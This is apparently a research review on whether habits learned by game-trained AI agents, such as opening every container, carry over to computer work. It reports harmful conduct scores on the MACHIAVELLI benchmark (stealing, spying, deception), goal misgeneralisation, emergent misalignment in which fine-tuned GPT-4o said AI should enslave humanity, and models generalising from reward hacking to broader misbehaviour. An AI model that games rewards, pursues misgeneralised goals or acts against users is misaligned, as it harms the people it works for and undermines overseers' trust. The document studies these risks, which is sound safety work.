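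Causal confusion could lead a policy to open containers in more situations than the players did. If players mostly open chests when they are short of food, a policy that attends only to the chest, and not to the food bar that is also on the screen, would open chests even when it had plenty to eat. If larger models learn the right cue more often, as in the braking example, they may also copy the players' reasons for looting more closely.

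The ByteDance team that built Game-TARS met causal confusion on a much larger scale. It trained its model on about 500 billion tokens (pieces of text and images), which included more than 20,000 hours of play. According to *Game-TARS*, over 90% of the recorded actions were the same as the one immediately before. Ordinary cloning therefore rewards a network for repeating itself. To prevent this, the team gave repeated actions less weight in the loss:

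$$L = -\sum_t \omega_t \log P(a_t \mid H_t), \qquad \omega_t = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k_t - 1}$$

$H_t$ is the history of screens and actions, and $k_t$ counts how many times in a row the action has now occurred. A new action has a weight of 1, its first repetition 0.5, the next 0.25, and so on. Ten consecutive frames with the same action have a total weight of 1.998 instead of 10.

With the ordinary loss, the model predicted 59% of actions correctly overall but only 12% of those that differed from the previous action. With the new loss, the figures were 47% and 39%. The agent's success rate rose from 14.5% to 22.2% in combat tasks and rose less in other tasks.

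This addresses the habit of repeating the last action, but it does nothing against looting and might even encourage it. Suppose each of the 100 players from before has been walking forward for ten steps when the chest comes within reach. The 70 who open it perform a new action, which has a weight of 1, while the 30 who walk past repeat "forward" for the eleventh time, which has a weight of 1/1,024. The loss is now lowest when the probability of opening the chest is 0.9996, instead of 0.7. Even if only one of the 100 players had opened it, that probability would be 0.91.

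A real network will not reach these values, and later stages of training could correct them. But the drop in overall accuracy from 59% to 47% is consistent with a model that predicts changes too often. The published comparison measures success, variety and the number of steps, but not whether the agent opens more things than players do.

*Game-TARS* also describes a habit that can override an instruction. When the prompt assigned jumping to the up arrow, the model might still press the space bar "out of habit", because most of the games in its training data use that key to jump. It also tended to keep pressing W, the usual key for walking forward, regardless of what was on the screen. The team randomly reassigned keys in the training data and stated the new assignment in the prompt, so that the model had to read it.

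This is more direct evidence of a game habit than anything reported for VPT, because the habit conflicted with an instruction. But the habit is pressing a key rather than pursuing a goal, and the conflict arose inside a game. In a file manager, a stray press of the space bar would probably do little harm, as with a stray R.

### Play that comes with instructions and reasons

VPT learned from recordings with no explanation of the players' goals. Google DeepMind's agents learned from play paired with language, so the network can learn to connect actions with requests.

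*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes the first SIMA agent, which learned to follow written instructions in research environments and commercial games. It could carry out hundreds of simple instructions, such as walking to a campfire. It learned language entirely from annotated gameplay, so it struggled with words missing from the annotations. It could not write text or reason about its actions.

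The SIMA Team built SIMA 2 from Gemini Flash-Lite, a smaller version of Google's general-purpose model. Before any training on gameplay, Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the training games. The team then trained it on recordings from research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim.

The recordings came from two main arrangements. In one, a person played freely and described the actions afterwards. In the other, one person watched and gave instructions while a second person carried them out, which ensured that each instruction came before the action and caused it.

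This difference affects the habit of opening containers. If a player is told to walk to the hut and passes three chests without opening them, the network learns from the recording to leave chests alone unless an instruction mentions them. It learns this less well from free play with descriptions added later, because a player who stops at a chest will describe opening it, which makes the detour look planned. And if players loot on the way while following instructions, the network learns that an instruction to walk to a hut allows looting.

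The SIMA Team mixed the gameplay with some of the ordinary data used to train Gemini because they found this crucial for preserving the model's ability to reason and hold a conversation. Keeping these abilities also affects the risk from game habits. An agent that still understands office work can tell a shared folder from a treasure chest in a game, but it is also able to open the folder if a game habit leads it to.

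Recordings of play contain little reasoning, so the SIMA Team had the larger Gemini Pro write thoughts and dialogue to match the player's actions in a relatively small number of good examples. These "bridge" examples are used to teach SIMA 2 to move between conversation, reasoning and action. The thoughts are plausible reconstructions, and the player may have had other reasons. For example, if a player opened a chest out of curiosity, Gemini Pro might write that the agent needed supplies.

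The bridge examples also include moments when the agent does nothing, so that it learns to stay still after finishing a task. This part of SIMA 2's training is the most relevant to an agent that renames a report and then keeps looking through files.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. Each task consisted of a saved game state, a written instruction and a program that checked whether the agent succeeded. The agent earned a reward for completing the task or for correctly answering a question about the game. Some tasks had extra rewards for following instructions. In a separate demonstration, SIMA 2 learned from its own play in games that were not part of this training.

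A program that checks whether the agent has gathered wood will generally give the reward even if the agent also emptied a cabinet on the way. Such rewards therefore don't discourage looting unless it takes so much time that the agent fails. For some tasks in its evaluation, the SIMA Team also limited how many actions the agent could take after finishing. An agent that kept rummaging would fail these tests, although they all take place in games.

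Game-TARS tried to record players' real reasons for their actions. For part of the data, players spoke their thoughts aloud as they played, at least three times a minute, and a language model tidied up the transcripts. This should capture a reason such as "I need food" more reliably than guessing it afterwards. But some players stopped playing while they talked, so the recordings often paired a thought with no action, which made it harder for the model to learn how reasons lead to actions. The team later kept only thoughts from which the model could predict the player's next action.

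### What developers filter out of recorded play

Several newer agents learn from large collections of recorded play. In *Lumine* (2025), ByteDance's Seed group trained an agent on the adventure game Genshin Impact. In *NitroGen* (2026), Magne, Awadalla and colleagues used web videos with an on-screen picture of a game controller that shows which buttons the player is pressing. For Open-P2P, Yue and colleagues paid experienced players to record more than 40 games. The table lists how much play each group kept and which recordings its filters targeted.

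| Agent | Recorded play kept | What the filters target |
|---|---|---|
| VPT | 70,000 of 270,000 hours | Logos and other overlays, other game modes |
| NitroGen | 40,000 of 71,000 hours | Segments in which the player was active less than half the time |
| Open-P2P | More than 8,300 hours | Stuck keys, too many keys at once, inactivity, improbable play |
| Lumine | 1,731 of 2,424 hours | 95% of idle moments, camera jitter |
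| Player-1 | 16.4 hours | Incomplete, inactive or repetitive recordings |

These criteria remove recordings that are technically faulty or uninformative, but none of them concerns the player's conduct, so they keep clear footage of a player who robs everyone. Open-P2P's games include Grand Theft Auto V, in which stealing cars is an ordinary way to get around.

Baker and colleagues did not expect their Minecraft models to cause direct harm. But they warned that as the method spreads to other domains, including computer use, developers will have to deal with harms such as "emulating inappropriate behavior".

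Some filters may affect an agent's conduct by accident. Three of the groups in the table filter explicitly for activity, and Lumine's filter removes nearly all idle moments, so the training data contains much less waiting than the players did. NitroGen's developers had a good reason to filter, since a model trained on the raw videos predicted "do nothing" too often. But the filtered data may contain few examples of a player who has finished and stops. ByteDance's group seems to have been aware of this problem, because it kept the idle moments in a later 15-hour set so that Lumine would learn when to wait.

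Open-P2P's last criterion favours conventional play. The researchers ran a small policy over each recording and flagged those to which it assigned a low probability. If most players loot, a player who never opens a chest will look slightly more unusual than one who opens them all. The effect is probably small, and people reviewed the flagged recordings before deciding which to keep.

The instructions developers give players can matter more than the filter. ByteDance's group asked its contractors to complete the story of Genshin Impact's first region and explore more than 80% of the map, an assignment that will lead players to search many out-of-the-way places. The group also deliberately kept aimless and confusing behaviour in the data because it helps the model cope with unusual situations.

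After this first stage of training, the model could "instinctively interact with nearby objects, NPCs, and enemies" (NPCs are game-controlled characters). But it had trouble stopping what it was doing, for instance to go to a particular place. This resembles the aimless gathering that Google DeepMind saw when it removed language from the first SIMA agent. The group used a similar remedy, adding 200 hours of play with instructions, taken mainly from moments when the player switched activities.

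Lumine also shows that behaviour copied from one game can carry over to others. Without further training, the agent completed 100 minutes of missions in Wuthering Waves and the opening chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which takes about five hours. Both games resemble Genshin Impact, where it learned, so walking up to glowing objects and pressing a key will often be the right thing to do. The result is evidence that tendencies carry over between similar games, but it doesn't show that they carry over to office work.

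NitroGen has less opportunity to carry game habits into other software. Its only input is the current frame, it takes no written instructions, and it outputs button presses and joystick positions for a game controller. Most office software ignores controller input, so even a strong looting habit would have no effect there unless someone gave the model a different set of controls.

Developers could try to filter the recordings by conduct. In the example of the 100 players, removing the 70 recordings with looting would change the probability of looting that minimizes the loss from 0.7 to zero. But the agent would then have no examples of how to open a chest, and would be little use to a player who asked it to find food. Looting is also acceptable in most of these games, so developers would have to decide which instances are undesirable.

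Recordings with instructions offer a better criterion, because a developer could keep the looting that was requested and remove the looting that happened on the way to something else. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) already provides recordings from 21 big-budget games, with video and actions matched to instructions for both short and long stretches of play. An agent trained on data sorted this way would still see many chests opened, but nearly always after a request to open them.

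## Prompted and trained agents compared in the same games

Several groups have run prompted and trained agents on the same games. Most measured skill, meaning how much of a task the agent completes, while fewer measured conduct, meaning what the agent takes or whom it harms along the way. A looting habit is a matter of conduct, so the skill results are only indirect evidence about it. They still help in interpreting the conduct results, because an agent has to reach a chest before it can loot it.

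### Skill in familiar and unfamiliar games

The SIMA Team tested unmodified Gemini models on automatically scored tasks in SIMA 2's ten training environments. The larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0% of them and Flash-Lite completed 3.2%, although the team had put considerable effort into prompting the models to produce properly formatted actions. After gameplay training, SIMA 2 came close to the success rate of people who already knew the games.

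SIMA 2 and Flash-Lite share a base model, so the gap between them comes from the training. But the comparison puts the prompted design at a disadvantage. The SIMA 2 team mentions prompt engineering but none of the memory, self-checking or stored skills that Cradle adds to a model. Without these additions, GPT-4o also failed most of Cradle's test tasks. Some tasks in the comparison had time limits as short as three seconds, which could lower the score of a model that replies slowly.

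ByteDance's researchers tested a small version of their agent in games it had not trained on. *Game-TARS* reports that in VizDoom, a test environment based on the shooter Doom, the agent peeked round corners and dodged projectiles. It earned more reward than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost all of the four maps. The researchers also compared it with GPT-5 and human beginners in four browser games, pausing each game while the models computed. The agent beat the beginners in two of them.

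Part of the gap in Doom may come from how the models reason. When Game-TARS itself had to reason before every action, its Doom score fell from 13.2 to 7.2, mainly because it wrongly concluded that it had reached a goal and stopped acting. The same change raised its score in the number puzzle 2048 from 445 to 986. A general model that reasons before each key press may have the same handicap in a shooter, however much information about games it has. Varying the training of a single model gives better evidence that game data helps. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised the model's success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%.

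ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent for both games and ordinary computer work. On 15 browser games, it scored an average of 59.8, where 100 is the human score. OpenAI's computer-use agent scored 24.7 and Anthropic's 21.6. But UI-TARS-2 had trained on those 15 games. The researchers also tried it on six games from a separate benchmark, where it competed with general models:

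| Game | UI-TARS-2 | OpenAI o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 1,783 | 1,955 | 1,025 |
| Tetris | 16.0 | 31.0 | 12.3 |
| 2048 | 117.1 | 128.2 | 120.5 |
| Candy Crush | 163.2 | 106.0 | 177.3 |
| Ace Attorney | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Here o3 did better in five of the six games, so much of what UI-TARS-2 gained from playing seems specific to the games it practised. The Doom result suggests that such gains can transfer to new games, although Game-TARS had trained on more than 500 games, which may well have included other shooters.

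UI-TARS-2 also shows how game training can get into an office agent by an unusual route. The researchers trained separate copies of one model for games, web browsing and other computer tasks, then took a weighted average of their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \theta_k, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1, \quad \alpha_k \ge 0$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the weights of copy $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is its share in the average. The merged model did almost as well as the best specialist in each field. Averaging does not separate skills from habits, so a tendency from the game copy could carry over to the model that handles files, perhaps in weaker form. The published tests would not detect this, because they count completed tasks.

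### What SIMA 2 lost outside games

The SIMA Team also tested how gameplay training affected abilities unrelated to games. The table gives the change in score relative to the same Gemini model without that training.

| Test | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
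| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These changes are relative, so a model that had solved 60% of the AIME problems would solve about 45% after supervised training and 51% after reinforcement learning. The team calls the reductions modest, which is fair for programming, but a quarter of the mathematics score is a substantial loss. Some of the recovery after reinforcement learning may be due to chance, because AIME has only 30 problems a year.

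This result in the SIMA 2 comparison bears most directly on the claim about risk. Gameplay training changed how the model handles purely written problems, even though the team had mixed in ordinary data to preserve its abilities. A prompted framework cannot cause such a loss because it does not change the model's weights.

This result is still about skill. A model can forget how to solve equations without picking up a habit of opening folders, or vice versa. The losses may not be specific to games either, since further training on almost any narrow material can cause forgetting. Testing this would require training a second copy of Flash-Lite on an equal amount of other material, such as recorded office work, and giving it the same tests.

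### Newer prompted models

In 2025, the SIMA Team concluded from unmodified Gemini's low scores that large-scale training on text and images does not produce competent action in 3D worlds, and that developers have to train for it explicitly. Later models make this conclusion look less certain.

Aggarwal and Welleck entered four competitions in 2026 with an agent that ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with no training for any of them. In the building-navigation contest, the agent stopped within three metres of its destination in 87.3% of attempts, compared with 90.7% for the best other entry. In the contest for marking parts of 3D scans, it scored 25.9 on the stricter accuracy measure, compared with 21.5 for the best other entry.

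When the agent clicked on a drawer handle, separate models inside the software proposed the handle's exact outline, and one of these models had been fine-tuned on the dataset behind the contest. The software also finished each operation before starting the next, so nothing happened while the agent was thinking. A shooter provides neither this kind of help nor a pause to think. The competitions measured skill, and none of them involved a commercial game. But navigating an unfamiliar building from screenshots is close to what unmodified Gemini failed at a year earlier. However, Google may have trained the newer models on similar tasks before release.

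*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested prompted models on 25 commercial text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s, including Zork. The player types commands such as "open mailbox" and reads what happens. Each model received the full history of its game, had 500 steps and could not use outside tools. GPT-5 did best, reaching an average of 37.8% of the checkpoints on the way to the end, but it finished none of the games. With the official hint booklets in its prompt, it reached 70.0% and finished five. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so these figures probably understate what prompted models can do at the end of 2026.

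The software also let the models return to any earlier point in the game. Phan and colleagues found that this raised the progress of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by more than ten percentage points. Players often try something drastic and then reload, which would be a bad way to handle someone's files. But these models reloaded because the prompt offered the command, so the reloading does not show a habit.

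### Conduct in MACHIAVELLI

The best-known comparison of conduct uses MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games that Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, the agent reads a passage and chooses from a list of actions, some of which earn points or unlock achievements. Thirty of the games are for testing.

Labels show whether an action involves harms such as stealing, spying, trespassing, deception or killing. According to *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, a 2026 post about a new version of the benchmark, language models wrote these labels, which agreed well with a set written by people. An agent's violation score is the number of scenes in which it broke a rule, scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. Separate scores measure the power the agent gains and how often it makes other characters worse off.

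Pan and colleagues compared agents trained by reinforcement learning with prompted agents based on GPT-4. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on the ten test games with the widest range of harms, replacing GPT-4 with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 that anyone can download. One version of the prompt listed the achievements to aim for, the current scene and the available actions. Another added a statement encouraging ethical behaviour.

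They trained a separate agent for each game, over 50,000 steps in that same game. It learned a value $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the points that will follow if it takes action $a$ in scene $s$. A third type of agent, which Pan and colleagues had designed, trained with an "artificial conscience":

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda \,\mathbb{1}\left[f_{\text{harm}}(s,a) > \gamma\right]$$

A separate language model, $f_{\text{harm}}$, estimates how harmful the action is. If the estimate exceeds the threshold $\gamma$, the action loses $\lambda$ points of value. With $\lambda = 5$, robbing a merchant would drop from 8 points to 3, below an honest job worth 4.

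The table gives the results. Points are a percentage of those available in the game, and the last column is the violation score divided by the points.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Stealing | Trespassing | Killing | Violations per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 8.3 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 134 | 197 | 162 | 5.5 |
| Trained with the conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 105 | 102 | 102 | 3.8 |
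| Prompted | 12.8 | 104 | 91 | 111 | 81 | 8.1 |
| Prompted, with the ethical statement | 12.4 | 97 | 80 | 104 | 77 | 7.8 |

The agent trained for points committed over 50% more violations than the prompted agent and trespassed nearly twice as often as an agent choosing at random. These figures alone suggest that game-trained policies are riskier, but the prompted agent did more harm relative to the points it scored. It scored hardly more points than the random agent, so there is little sign that it was pursuing a goal.

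The agent with the conscience kept 93% of the trained agent's points but committed only about a tenth as many violations in excess of random choice. Most of the harm was therefore unnecessary for scoring well in these games. The trained agent caused it because its reward did not penalize it. These two agents differed only in their training signal, which changed behavior much more than the ethical statement changed the prompted agent's behavior.

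That statement lowered the overall violation score by about 6%. Stealing fell from 91 to 80, but spying rose from 105 to 112 and deception stayed about the same. With ten playthroughs per agent, changes of this size could be partly noise. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 is also a poor guide to how well current models follow such an instruction.

Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves the trained weights alone and corrects the agent's choices as it plays. It mixes two sets of probabilities:

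$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{RL}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{attribute}}(a)$$

$P_{\text{RL}}$ comes from the trained agent and $P_{\text{attribute}}$ from a classifier that favours actions without a particular harm. If the agent would steal with probability 0.8 and the classifier gives stealing 0.1, an equal mix gives 0.45. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the average violation score fell to 100, but the points fell to 15.6, so the correction reduced skill far more than the conscience did. Software around a trained policy can also make its conduct worse. By favouring harmful actions instead, the researchers brought agents with a conscience most of the way back to the original level of deception and killing, again without changing any weights.

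Each trained agent learned which choices earned reward in a single story and was tested only in that story. The results show that reward training produces harmful conduct when the game rewards it, which is a plausible first step towards a habit, but not that the agent would behave the same way outside the game.

### Recent scores on the benchmark

*MACHIAVELLI*, an entry in the public AI test collection Inspect Evals, gives results from June 2026 for three prompted models on all 30 test games. Scores are again scaled so that random choice equals 100.

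| Model | Achievements | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 134 | 92 | 99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 122 | 93 | 101 |

All three violation scores are slightly better than chance, but the models did worse in some categories. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* singles out Claude Sonnet for spying and Claude Opus for vandalism. On the same scale, the trained agent in Mujtaba and colleagues' ten games would score about 210 for achievements. Even a strong model from 2026 therefore seems to unlock far fewer achievements than a small network trained on the game, though the sets of games differ.

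The main reason may be the test rather than the model. The prompt contains only the current scene, so a model has no record of promising to return a ring three scenes ago. This would also explain why Qwen3-4B, a tiny model, comes close to Sonnet. The evaluator ran each game once per model, so small differences are unreliable.

In the original software, if a model's reply contains no valid option number, the program picks an option at random. A model that never gave a valid answer would therefore score about 100 on everything, the same as random play. Claude Haiku tended to start thinking aloud instead of giving only a number. The 2026 run used a different answering system for the Claude models, so it is unclear how much this affected Haiku's low achievement score.

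Other researchers have built on the benchmark without comparing the two designs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* includes it among six tests in a risk index for leading models, alongside the harm score from *TextQuests*. *Survival Games* (2025) applies a similar list of harms to language-model agents that compete for scarce food. The researchers marked one agent as spying because it watched a neighbour for a chance to get extra food.

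### When a weak player looks harmless

An agent that gets stuck early in a game has fewer chances to do harm. Phan and colleagues scored 22 prompted models on both progress and harm, which allows a rough estimate of this effect. The weakest player, Llama 4 Scout, made 4.8% progress and had the lowest harm score, 7.4. GPT-5 made 37.8% progress and had a harm score of 17.2. Across all 22 models, without hints, the correlation between progress and harm works out to about 0.5, so differences in progress would account for about a quarter of the variation in harm.

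Some of the remaining difference comes from the models themselves. With the same prompt and games, Grok 4 and o3 made almost the same progress (31.2% and 30.9%), but Grok 4's harm score was 63% higher (30.4 against 18.7). That gap is as large as the one in violations between the trained agent and random choice in MACHIAVELLI, though the two scales are not the same. It is therefore risky to credit a difference in conduct to gameplay training when the agents also have different base models. This problem applies fully to the study by Mujtaba and colleagues, which compared a network trained for a single game with a general language model.

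The length of play matters too, because both benchmarks add up harm over a whole game. When Phan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 800 steps instead of 500, its progress rose only from 23.2% to 25.4%, while its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8. They recommend dividing harm by the number of steps when games differ in length. In MACHIAVELLI, an agent that harmed others at the random agent's rate but played for 62% longer would also get a violation score of 162. Longer play could account for part of the trained agent's increase, but probably not all of it, since its trespassing rose by 97% and its spying by only 30%.

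A fairer test would give one copy of a base model a prompted framework, train another copy on gameplay, and compare their harm per step at similar levels of progress. Chen and colleagues already have the main components in their Grand Theft Auto environment, including one Qwen model with and without navigation training. They would need to record what each version takes or damages on the way to its destination, then give both the same task outside the game, tidying a folder of reports.

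## Whether training on one task changes conduct on others

A habit stored in an agent's weights by gameplay training matters outside games only if it carries over to other tasks. As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of how a gameplay-trained agent behaves on desktop or web tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues could have tested whether training on games changes conduct outside them, because they have three versions of each Player-1 model: the original, one trained only on recorded play, and one that also practised in their small games. But they compared the versions only in games. They also tried the agent in Watch Dogs 2, a commercial game it had not trained on, with instructions to find and enter a car. It walked up to a car, got in and drove off through the city. This shows that it could follow instructions skilfully in a new game, but it isn't evidence of a habit.

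Each existing study covers part of the question. Some trained a model on games but measured its reasoning or its goals within the game, while others measured conduct after training on something other than games.

### Learning the wrong goal in a simple game

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

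They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent trained on a reward $R$, but in the new situation it acts capably as if it were maximising a different reward $R'$. An agent that just fell into the lava more often would show a failure of capability instead.

During training, an agent earned 10 points on every level whether it had learned to "get the coin" or "run to the right". If 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, an agent that always reached the right-hand end would average about 9.8 points, or slightly more if it sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that even this small share of random levels greatly improved the goal the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went for the coin wherever it was. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy, in which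 the agent kept learning in the altered levels without any rewards there.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closer to the container habit. The agent explored mazes, collected keys and used them to open chests, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward. An office agent that copies files "in case they are useful" would be making a similar mistake.

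It can be hard to predict which feature of its training a network will learn to respond to. The same researchers trained an agent to walk to a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour rather than the shape. A network that has learned to open chests may likewise have learned to respond to the lid, to the "press R" hint, or to anything closed, and only the last would carry over to opening a folder.

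These agents were small networks without language, and each test changed one feature of the game they had trained on. The experiments therefore show that rewards do not determine what an agent will pursue in a new situation, but they do not show that a goal can spread from a game to other software. Training on many games would not necessarily help either. Placing the coins randomly worked because running to the right then sometimes failed, but most adventure games reward looting, so a model could train on 500 of them without encountering a container it should have left alone.

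### Moral conduct in games with simple rules

Studies of language models have tested conduct more directly, using games from economics. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each player might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does.

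Tennant and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on this game by reinforcement learning, using rewards based on moral theories. A utilitarian reward depends on the consequences for everyone. If it adds up both players' points, mutual cooperation earns 6, lone defection 4 and mutual defection 2, so cooperating becomes the better choice. A deontological reward depends on the action itself. For example, it might penalise a player for defecting against someone who cooperated.

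The model then applied what it had learned to similar games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games are too much like the training game to prove that the conduct generalises. It also criticises the study for looking only at the model's choices, not its reasoning.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used a version of the dilemma in which one player moves first. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on worked solutions, one set calculated for a purely selfish player and another for a morally motivated one. This design is useful for studying game habits because both sets use the same game and differ only in conduct. A developer could similarly train two copies of a model on the same adventure game, one on recordings with looting and one on recordings without it.

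Of the published studies, *Pedagogical Games* comes closest to testing whether conduct learned in games spreads to other tasks. It fine-tuned a language model only on numerical games with no moral language, using rewards based on explicit moral rules. The model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated subject matter.

The effect appeared after repeated public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot that everyone shares, but not after games in which two players return each other's favours or slights. It also appeared only when the difficulty of the games suited the model's abilities.

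This is good evidence that training on a game can change a model's weights in ways that affect its conduct elsewhere. The training games contained only numbers, so the model cannot have been copying phrases from them. But the rewards were designed to produce good conduct, so the study does not show that a model rewarded for looting would loot elsewhere. The failure of the two-player games also suggests that conduct learned in a game is far from certain to spread to other tasks.

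### Reasoning that improves through play

Training on a game can improve a model's skills on very different tasks. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts images and text, on the arcade game Snake. The model saw a board position and had to name the best and the worst next move. It received 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. The training contained no equations or worked solutions, but the model's scores on mathematics tests rose.

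The table shows the results, including two comparisons the researchers ran with the same game. The last column contains arithmetic questions about pictures of 3D blocks.

| Training on Snake | Mathematics | Geometry | Block scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with random answers marked correct | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
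| Imitation of correct answers | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |

The random answers brought little improvement, so the gains came mostly from learning to play well. However, the training prompts also gave the model advice, such as to calculate the distance to each apple. Without this advice, the mathematics score was only 48.0, barely above the original model's, though the score on block scenes still rose to 80.4. Much of the small gain in mathematics may therefore come from practising calculation rather than from Snake itself.

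Imitation on the same game data had a very different effect from reinforcement learning, lowering the mathematics score by almost ten points. This resembles SIMA 2's losses after supervised training on gameplay. Reinforcement learning seems to have preserved the model's other abilities better. After the model trained on Snake and a puzzle about rotating objects, its average score on general vision tests was 72.2, down from 72.4. If habits spread in the same way as these side effects, an agent's conduct on other tasks would depend on how it learned from games as well as whether it did.

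In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play three games against copies of themselves: noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a negotiation game. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its average to 39.7%, so imitation helped here. One possible reason is that Qwen3-4B-Base had not yet been trained as an assistant, and almost any practice in answering step by step might help such a model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, gained only 2.0 percentage points from self-play.

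Liu and colleagues found methods in the models' written reasoning that also appeared in the models' solutions to mathematics problems. Two of these were working through all the cases one by one and calculating expected value. For example, a bet that wins 2 chips with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 1 gains 0.2 chips on average, and the same calculation works in a probability exam. These methods are more abstract than any move in a game. The container habit would need this kind of transfer, in which checking every case could become opening every folder in a file manager. But Liu and colleagues measured reasoning and playing strength, so their results don't show whether this happens.

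The reward also did not depend on how a model won. *Stratagem* (2026), a later study based on SPIRAL, explains that the game engine gives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If a misleading remark in the negotiation game led to a win, training would make such remarks more likely. It would be worth testing these models for honesty as well as mathematics.

### Narrow training on bad examples

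The best-known evidence that conduct can spread from one task to others comes from language models trained on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. Nature Asia, the publisher's regional website, reports that they saw similar effects in other models.

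The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but a version fine-tuned to write it did so more than 80% of the time. Nature Asia reports that the fine-tuned version also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it might answer that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes answered other questions with harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

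*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that are especially relevant to games. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect on other tasks, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the training examples presented as educational. So the insecure code alone did not cause the effect. It seems to have mattered whether the model was harming someone who had asked for help or giving them what they wanted.

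Looting in a game is more like the educational code, because nobody is deceived when a player empties a chest. But the educational examples included a written statement of their purpose, whereas a recording of gameplay usually consists of images and key presses, so the model has to recognise from the screen that it is a game.

Researchers still disagree about why emergent misalignment occurs. According to Nature Asia, Betley and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces bad behaviour in general, but how that behaviour spreads remains unclear. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes emergent misalignment as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training.

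Another explanation is that general misbehaviour is easier to learn than misbehaviour confined to a single task. *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a post on the blog Intelligibberish, summarises experiments in which the general solution achieved a lower loss than the narrow one and was more robust to disturbances. Separate training runs also arrived at the same internal representation of general misalignment. The general solution is plausibly easier because a narrow one has to include both the bad behaviour and the boundary around it. In games, "take what you find" would then be easier to learn than "take what you find, but only in games". But a large pretrained model already distinguishes games from other software, which should make the boundary easy to learn. If the training data also included examples of ordinary work, a model that ignored the boundary would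 have a higher loss.

Reward hacking may be closer to gameplay training, because an agent that practises for points can discover exploits by itself. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) found that training models on examples of cheating in otherwise harmless tasks led to broader misbehaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect in a model that learned to cheat through its own attempts, rather than by imitating examples, during reinforcement learning in the company's production programming environments.

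*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reviews earlier studies of closed models, in which the misalignment appeared in both safety tests and realistic agent tasks. It criticises such studies for giving few training details, which makes them hard to reproduce or extend to other models. In its own experiments, a model's earlier safety training could make harm more or less likely, depending on the environment's design.

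A game exploit is not always a hack in this sense, because using a shortcut that the designers overlooked may be part of the fun. Cheating on a programming test is different because the model has some reason to know that the user wanted working code. Whether exploiting a game affects a model the same way as cheating on a test is an open question, and the answer probably depends on what the prompt says about the purpose of the task.

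### Training without bad examples

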